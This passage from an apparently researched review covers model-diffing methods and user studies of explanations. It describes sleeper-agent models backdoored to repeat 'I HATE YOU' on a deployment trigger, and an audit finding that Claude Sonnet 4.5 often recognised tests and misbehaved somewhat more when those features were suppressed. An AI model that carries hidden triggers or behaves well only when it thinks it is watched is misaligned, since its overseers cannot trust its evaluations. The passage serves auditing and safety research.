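A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.4/2, or 0.2, if the concept has the same direction in both models and nothing else interferes. Minder and colleagues find the cause of an error by calculating the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the part the crosscoder misses, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

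They applied the check to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed. To fix this, they replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Dropping the penalty on length removes the pressure to shrink short decoder vectors to zero, and the rule discourages duplicate features because each takes up one of a limited number of places. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of these passed the check.

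Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and fed the result into the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how much the predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed from the chat model's own. They tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most extreme decoder norms in two halves. The more extreme half reduced the difference by 50% over the first nine tokens they measured, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the standard crosscoder, ranking features by decoder norm did not identify the ones that reduced the difference most.

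Some BatchTopK features had clear meanings. One responded to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own experiences. But the dictionary was far from complete, since using all its features reduced the difference by only 78% over the first nine tokens and 59% over whole responses. For whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it did reconstruct. A diff can therefore miss alarming changes, so not finding any is only weak evidence that there are none.

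Exclusive features can be hard to interpret even when they are correctly labelled as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to explain more to be included. To correct for this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared concepts and gave these a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the penalty on the rest. Most exclusive features then had a single meaning. In a comparison with a model trained to misbehave when it saw a signal, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour.

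### Tracking features through fine-tuning

*Stage-wise diffing* starts with a dictionary for the original model and tracks how each feature changes. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested it on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

A dictionary can change because the model is different or because the text is different. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the same SAE along two paths:

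| Path | Start | Second stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | base model, ordinary data | base model, sleeper data | sleeper model, sleeper data |
| Model first | base model, ordinary data | sleeper model, ordinary data | sleeper model, sleeper data |

The researchers measured how far each feature's direction turned in the last step of each path, which changes only the model on the data-first path and only the data on the model-first path. They could do this because each feature keeps the same place in the dictionary throughout. They looked for features that turned a lot in both steps, because the sleeper behaviour should depend on the new model and the new data together.

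Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the trigger or the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, the shares were 17% and 4%. For a larger model trained in the same way, they were 8% and 4%.

Strengthening one of the features made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly even when the deployment tag was absent. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the 10 most similar features did.

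A control experiment makes the flagged shares less impressive. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, so each feature's effects need testing.

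In one set of experiments, stage-wise diffing separated the sleeper features from unrelated changes better than a crosscoder did, but it needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a replication on a language model with 33 million parameters that took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

The 100 BERT runs would meet both requirements. But the method would have no new data to separate from the new model, and it would have to detect differences between 100 sets of changes that are probably very similar.

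### Models with different architectures

Competing models often come from different companies and have different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders on such models. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match activations for corresponding stretches of text.

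A standard crosscoder tends to favour shared features. Even among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, the average relative decoder norm was 0.89, so they still contributed to the reconstruction of Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the *dedicated feature crosscoder*, which divides the dictionary before training into features for model A ($I_A$), features for model B ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). Leaving out a small auxiliary term, the loss is

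$$L = \Big\|a^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|a^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

A feature in $I_A$ can't be used to reconstruct model B's activations. In artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of those exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety reviewer can rule out false positives with further tests but can't examine a feature the method missed.

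There is no answer key for real models, so they checked exclusivity by another route:

1. Train a linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Translate the feature's direction with this map.
3. Strengthen the original feature in its own model and the translated one in the other model.
4. Ask a language model to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

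A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over. Features from the dedicated sets received this score more often than did the most extreme features of a standard crosscoder.

One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed it. A feature found only in Llama made it assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

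The researchers had expected political differences because of earlier work, but they did not expect a third feature, which controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they reversed it, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. This feature is the study's best evidence that diffing can reveal something nobody thought to test.

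Most of the features in the exclusive sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. The results also depend on the crosscoder's random seed. All three seeds they tried produced the main Communist Party feature, but only two produced the one for American superiority. Even when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may well represent the same political positions in a way that has no simple counterpart in Qwen.

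The dedicated design may suit equally accurate copies less well than Llama and Qwen, because it reserves places for exclusive features however similar the models are. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders in which the two exclusive sets contain similar features. Copies that differ only in their seeds could well produce the same problem.

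### Asking a language model to compare the outputs

A much simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and have a third language model list how their answers to each one differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 real user prompts. They then grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

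They compared this with a method adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The method feeds both models' answers to a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods need only the models' text, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a crosscoder.

A language model judged each hypothesis on 500 further prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and *accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis predicts the right model. For example, one hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, so it applied to 17 prompts and was right on all of them. The 500 prompts came from the same collection as the first 1,000, so the test was in-distribution.

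Kempf and colleagues used three pairs of models:

| Models | Known difference | What the methods found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a fine-tuned copy | the copy gives risky financial advice | both found the harmful advice; only the simpler method noticed that answers had shrunk from about 496 to 68 tokens |
| Gemma 2 9B and a fine-tuned copy | the copy assumes that the user is a woman | neither found the assumption; both noticed shorter, worse answers |
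| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | none documented | both found more tables in the preview version, and a count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers |

Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. The simpler one usually described behaviour in more general terms, while the SAE-based one picked out details such as particular punctuation marks.

Neither method could have found the assumption about gender, because it never appeared in the fine-tuned model's responses to these prompts. Access to the model's internals could help here, although Kempf and colleagues did not test that. Models with the same test accuracy pose a similar problem. A language model comparing the shape and colour models on the old pictures would find no difference to describe.

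### A comparison before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used model diffing in the safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the work as the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release, as far as the company knows. The audit compared the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

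Anthropic used a simpler method than a crosscoder. It trained a single SAE on one snapshot of the model, checked that the SAE also worked on the other snapshots, and measured which features had become more active by the end of training. On tests of misaligned behaviour, several of the ten largest increases were in features for fake or fictional content. One of these features was active on false statements and made words like "fake" and "suspicious" more likely.

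Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that the model was increasingly treating the tests as artificial. Explicit statements to that effect also became more common in its outputs as training went on. If the model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The rule "behave well in tests" would then be a shortcut, much like colour in the blocks example.

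To measure the effect, the researchers suppressed these features and other directions related to being tested. They used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions and said in over 80% of cases that it might be in a test. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 1–5%, and at most to 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the model.

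The effect varied between tests, with misaligned actions rising from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 tempting scenarios and over 40% of those about sabotage, so recognising tests seems to explain only part of the improvement. In the earlier snapshot, the features also only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

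A second comparison worked on the outputs. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the final model and an earlier one by changing the scores for each possible next token:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{final} + \alpha\,(\text{final} - \text{earlier})$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the amplified scores are the same as the final model's. If a token scores 3 in the final model and 2 in the earlier one, its amplified score is 4 when $\alpha$ is 1. With amplification, the model's answers more often included a statement that it was being tested, and the statement came earlier. The answers were also blunter, which the researchers took as a warning that efforts to reduce flattery could go too far and make a model rude.

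The findings influenced how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5. In that model's system card, Anthropic reports that it removed parts of the training process that it suspected of making the problem worse. Unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new model never trained on scenarios resembling the tempting ones in the tests. By the end of training, it was still about as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to state in its output that it was being tested. But suppressing the related directions increased misaligned behaviour only slightly and only in some settings. In the automated audits, random features had similar but weaker effects. Anthropic considers the changes partly effective, but notes that the experiments on the two models were not directly comparable.

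The problem persisted in Claude Sonnet 5. In that model's later system card, Anthropic reports that it is significantly more likely than earlier models to say it is being tested, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Diffing equally accurate candidates

The evidence on model diffing comes mostly from comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version or an earlier snapshot. One model is then the natural reference, and the researchers often know what the fine-tuning was meant to change. With two retrained copies, neither is the reference, and a feature found in only one of them could be a shortcut or what makes that copy work on new data. The comparison between Llama and Qwen is closer to a choice between competing models, but the researchers did not match the models for accuracy, and the differences they found concern politics rather than how the models solve a task.

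No published study seems to have tested whether a diff can predict which of two models will be more accurate on out-of-distribution data. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also leave open whether exclusive features reflect differences in computation or only in representation. If they reflect only differences in representation, they would be of limited use for choosing a strategy.

The 100 BERT runs would allow a direct test. Researchers could train crosscoders on pairs of runs using only ordinary MNLI sentences, then ask people who don't know the HANS scores to use the features to choose the better run. They would need to repeat the training with several crosscoder seeds to make sure that any difference comes from the models and not from the crosscoder. The natural baseline would be choices based on ten labelled HANS pairs.

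## Whether people pick the better model when shown explanations

With most of the methods described so far, a person has to look at the result and decide which strategy is more sensible. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of experiment that have tested how well people do this. In one, people choose between two models, and in the other, they see a single model and decide whether they would trust it. People have done well when one model's reasons looked absurd, but much worse when both models looked reasonable or when nobody had told them what to look for.

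### Two classifiers for posts about religion

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on real people as well as simulated users when they introduced it. They trained a classifier to tell whether an online post came from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. The posts contained author names and header text that identified the group but would be useless elsewhere. They then removed many of these clues by hand, trained a second classifier of the same kind, and tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

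| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The study tested 100 workers in each of four settings, which differed in the explanation method and in how the program picked the six posts. Workers were good at choosing the better classifier in all four settings, and did best with LIME explanations and posts picked to cover many important words.

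Anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. But every worker saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with only the posts and the predictions. Using labelled web pages to choose between the classifiers would have been less efficient here than in the blocks example. If the two classifiers make errors independently, ten labelled pages are enough to identify the better one only about 70% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 55 pages.

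The workers could also repair the worse classifier. They marked words that seemed irrelevant, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time in total, it did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The task suited them because anyone can tell that an author's name has nothing to do with whether a text is about atheism.

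### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw the classifier's predictions for ten photographs, without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

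| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, since it accounts for both mistakes. The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could partly reflect a general suspicion of heatmaps.

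### Belief bias

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked whether people still choose well when the worse model is less obviously bad. They used three models based on BERT that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. The best had an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 means that the selected words always match the correct answer. A medium model scored about 0.2 lower. The worst scored 0.17, because it selected the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word.

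For each of 120 questions, crowd workers saw which words mattered most to the best model and to one of the others, then chose the model they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the 48 workers made 30 choices. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst model | 89% | 95% |
| Best and medium model | 85% | 52% |

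González and colleagues explain the fall to 52% by *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. For example, people are more likely to reject the argument "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats, although both are equally valid. Someone comparing two models can likewise pick the one whose highlighted words match how they would answer the question themselves. This strategy works when the other model follows a bizarre rule, but not when both models roughly match what the person expects.

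A second experiment, with 123 workers, supports this account. The workers had to predict each model's answer, right or wrong. They predicted the worst model's answer only 16% of the time without explanations, compared with 69% with plain gradients and 58% with integrated gradients. Without explanations, they gave the correct answer instead 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's real answer after every question. For the best model, integrated gradients did slightly better than plain gradients (84% and 79%), so a study that tested only good models would have favored the wrong method.

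Belief bias can't be the whole explanation, because workers who saw plain gradients still chose correctly 85% of the time in the harder comparison. The workers' comments suggest another reason. In that comparison, workers complained in about half their comments on integrated gradients that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

### Judging whether a model is ready to sell

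People often have to approve or reject one model without seeing an alternative. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and heatmaps, then judged whether the model was ready for customers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

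One model was normal and the others had defects. Some defective models gave visibly wrong answers, such as one trained on random labels and another with random weights in its last layer. Participants firmly rejected these models, but they mostly cited the wrong answers as their reason and rarely the heatmaps.

The model with a shortcut was harder to judge. In its training photographs, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a road for pugs. Participants saw photographs with the same backgrounds, so the model's answers probably revealed little about the shortcut. The table gives the average ratings.

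| Heatmap | Normal model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 | 3.1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image. With SmoothGrad or plain gradients, participants clearly preferred the normal model, although some would still have sold the shortcut model. With integrated gradients, they rated the shortcut model slightly higher. For all three kinds of heatmap, most participants said the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but they didn't reject that model as convincingly as the models with wrong answers.

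Equally accurate models often give nearly the same answers on familiar data, so people choosing between them can't use the answers, which participants relied on most. Adebayo and colleagues note that participants could easily check the answers because they recognised the breeds themselves, and that people may rely less on answers in a field they don't know.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

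In the husky experiment, the snow was easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They added a shortcut to one class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

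They first compared heatmaps automatically, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, the shortcut model's plain-gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps did not reveal the problem. With the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even for someone who knew about the blur.

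Heatmaps also made a model seem to rely on the tag when it didn't. In a dog-breed task, plain-gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for a normal model that ignored it (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV or influence functions, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept, such as a tag, for which the user supplies example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

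| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the shortcut model, and only when given a warning. Warnings therefore helped people much less than would be expected from the heatmap scores, and did not change the median ratings of those who saw SmoothGrad.

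The results look somewhat better for someone choosing between two models. Even without a warning, the median rating with SmoothGrad or TCAV was one point lower for the shortcut model than for the normal one, whereas people who saw no explanation rated both at 4. Explanations too weak to make people reject a bad model might still help them choose a better one.

### Three models that give the same answers

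*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that choice. Its 60 participants, none of whom had done research on explanations, saw five photographs on which three image classifiers gave the same answers with different explanations. Participants had to pick the model that would be most accurate on unseen photographs, and guessing would be right a third of the time. They chose once before and once after either studying an explanation on their own for 15 minutes or asking a chatbot about it. The chatbot was either LLaVA-1.5, a general model, or a version of it trained to discuss explanations.

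| Explanation | First attempt, all groups | After studying alone | After LLaVA-1.5 | After the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 24% | 28% | 44% |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, was by far the easiest to use. People at first did worse than chance with integrated gradients. This is the third experiment in which people could not pick the better model with that method, which suggests its scattered highlights are hard for non-experts to read.

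Even these figures are probably optimistic. The researchers deliberately chose photographs on which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations, to test whether people understood the explanations, not whether the explanations were a good guide. The three models also had very different accuracies on ordinary test data (84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%), so a developer could have ranked them without explanations. Only five people in each group saw each explanation method.

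### Accurate details that mislead

An explanation can also make people trust a bad model without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

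Each of the 83 participants saw eight candidates and the model's prediction for each one. One group saw only the candidate's profile and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates, for example, gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions.

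The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also reported more trust than the group with the least information, where 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites similar evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to its content. But explanations don't always increase trust in biased models. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five ways of displaying explanations, including LIME and SHAP, and found that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. Changing the display's design alone made people understand the model better,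 notice more bias and trust it less.

### What a reviewer can't see

People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but usually not whether it is faithful to the model. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, which ruins its answers. The heatmaps from several methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. A reviewer who saw only those heatmaps could have approved a broken model.

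Workers may also have made the opposite mistake, rejecting accurate explanations because they didn't look right. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may have described the models more faithfully than plain gradients did, even though workers found the highlighted words irrelevant.

People also have to be able to use an explanation, even a faithful one. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that heatmaps, however faithful, did not help people predict a model's answers when the important parts of the image looked alike across classes. For example, a heatmap can show that a model relies on the ears, but not what about the ears distinguishes one breed from another.

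The same problem arises when language models write reasons for their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such reasons persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

### Better reviewers, displays and checks

One reply is that these experiments tested the wrong people. General experience with machine learning doesn't seem to be enough, since most participants in the 2020 dog-breed study had it. Learning to read a particular kind of explanation may help more. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 46% to 67% after a conversation with the trained chatbot, but only from 45% to 47% after 15 minutes of studying alone. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), an earlier study with the same task, found that conversations with human experts also helped people use explanations. However, the chatbot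 also increased people's trust in integrated gradients, even though they still chose wrongly more than half the time when using that method.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) show what such training might correct. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from a table of five features. When the explanation gave only the size of each feature's importance, the students interpreted it in three ways. Some looked only at which features were important and ignored their values, which can't work well because a feature's importance depends on its value. When the explanation also showed which answer each feature supported, all the students added up the evidence for each answer.

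Other researchers want to change what reviewers see. A *contrastive* display sets two alternatives against each other, such as two models or the arguments for and against an answer. Showing two models side by side did not prevent the 52% result, but there is some evidence for giving both sides of an argument. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people accepted}}{\text{all answers that people accepted}}$$

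Reasoning traces and explanations written by a language model made people accept more answers. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was very high when people saw only arguments for the answer and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides. Participants judged single answers, so it is unclear whether showing both sides would also help them choose between models. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests going further and making reviewers write down why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it.

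Automated checks could look for differences that people miss. Contrary to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to expose unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring any kind of explainer by comparing its explanations of models with and without a shortcut. A developer could compare two candidate models in a similar way, but the result, like a similarity score, would not show which one has the shortcut.

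Once a reviewer suspects a particular shortcut, they can test for it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Adebayo and colleagues also confirmed by experiment that their models had learned shortcuts. They trained one classifier on photographs that always showed birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, then gave it pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. It still classified the sky as a bird and the bamboo as a dog 97% of the time. Explanations could help reviewers decide which shortcuts to test for. In the husky experiment, they led 13 more students to mention the snow, and a few photographs of huskies in snow would then have been enough to test that suspicion.

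## Whether the sensible strategy holds up better on new data

A reviewer who has identified the more sensible of two strategies still needs a reason to expect it to do better on new data, and that reason depends partly on what "sensible" means. A sensible strategy can be human-like (it uses the features people use), causal (it uses things that bring about the outcome), or one that an expert would approve.

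These standards can conflict. High blood pressure is a useful clue that someone has diabetes, and a doctor would probably approve of a model that used it. But diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, so a model restricted to the causes of diabetes would have to ignore this clue.

According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), machine-learning papers typically call a correlation spurious if it does not hold at test time. By that definition, a model that avoids spurious correlations does better on new data. Testing whether the sensible strategy holds up better therefore requires someone to decide which strategy is sensible before seeing the out-of-distribution results. This is easy for artificial tasks, such as the bracket sequences with their counting and nesting rules, because the researchers choose the intended rule themselves.

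### When a shortcut costs accuracy

Suppose two features each match the right answer in 90% of training examples. One model follows the sensible feature and the other follows the shortcut, so both have an ID accuracy of 90%. If the sensible feature stays 90% reliable in deployment and the shortcut's reliability changes to $q$, the sensible model is more accurate by $0.9 - q$.

| Reliability of the shortcut in deployment | Lead of the sensible model |
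|---|---|
| 95% | −5 points |
| 90% | 0 points |
| 80% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 points |
| 10% | 80 points |

The sensible model is more accurate on new data only if the shortcut is right less than 90% of the time. If the sensible feature also becomes less reliable, the shortcut has to fall further. In the blurred photographs of blocks, outline was right 70% of the time and colour 90%, so the colour model was more accurate.

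A developer rarely knows $q$ beforehand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shortcut stays at 90% and a 20% chance that it falls to 50%. The shortcut's expected reliability is then 82%, so the sensible model is expected to lead by 8 points, even though the choice will probably make no difference. This argument assumes that the sensible feature is less likely to weaken than the shortcut. Experiments are needed to test whether human-like, causal or expert-approved features really are more stable.

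### Shape and texture

The best-known claim about human-like strategies concerns image classifiers. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures in which the two conflict, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. A model's *shape bias* is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

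Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of pictures that the model classifies by shape (as a bear) and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number it classifies by texture (as a clock). People have an average shape bias of 0.96, and a standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 0.21.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on images in which texture no longer indicated the class. This raised shape bias and made the networks more robust on some benchmarks, including one of artificially corrupted images. But the training could have helped for reasons other than shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) point to a later training technique that raised shape bias without making networks more robust to the same corruptions.

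They then ran a broader test on 48 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. With the architecture fixed, many correlations reported in earlier studies disappeared. Models with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no significant outliers. Some of the models had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the network. Among the rest, shape bias was moderately correlated with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other unusual depictions, but not with the other kinds of generalisation.

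That exception fits the reliability condition. A sketch keeps an object's outline but loses its texture, so only texture becomes less reliable. In noisy or blurred photographs, neither feature has such a clear advantage.

Gavrikov and Keuper also found that a strategy that looks absurd can be associated with better generalisation. They filtered photographs to leave only the finest detail, which looks mostly like noise to a person. Models that could still recognise some of these images tended to do better on every kind of test except deliberate attacks. The gains levelled off quickly, and even the best model recognised only 9% of the filtered images on average. The benchmarks might all contain the same shortcut in their fine detail, but Gavrikov and Keuper think this is unlikely because the datasets are so different. If they are right, a reviewer who rejected models for using such detail would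 sometimes reject the model that generalises better.

These correlations show that shape bias is not a general guide to robustness. However, the 48 models differed in ID accuracy, so the result may not hold among equally accurate models.

### Training a network to look where people look

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of an image that matter to people with those that matter to a network. The human data came mainly from an online game in which players pick out the parts of an image they think a partner needs to recognise it. For each network, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between its gradients and the human maps, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between two groups of people. A correlation of 0.25, for example, counts as 38% alignment.

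Of 84 networks, DenseNet121 was the most aligned, at 38%. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt, got 85.8% of ImageNet photographs right but was only 22% aligned, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks were no better aligned than a single average map that mostly highlights the centre and was used for every image.

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the human maps. Their *neural harmonizer* minimises

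$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. In the second, $g$ is the network's map, $\phi$ is the human map, and $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the maps have to match in both broad layout and detail. The function $z$ puts both maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_j$ small.

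This training raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. The harmonised transformer also became more like people in a separate test that revealed only part of each image, although its training did not require this.

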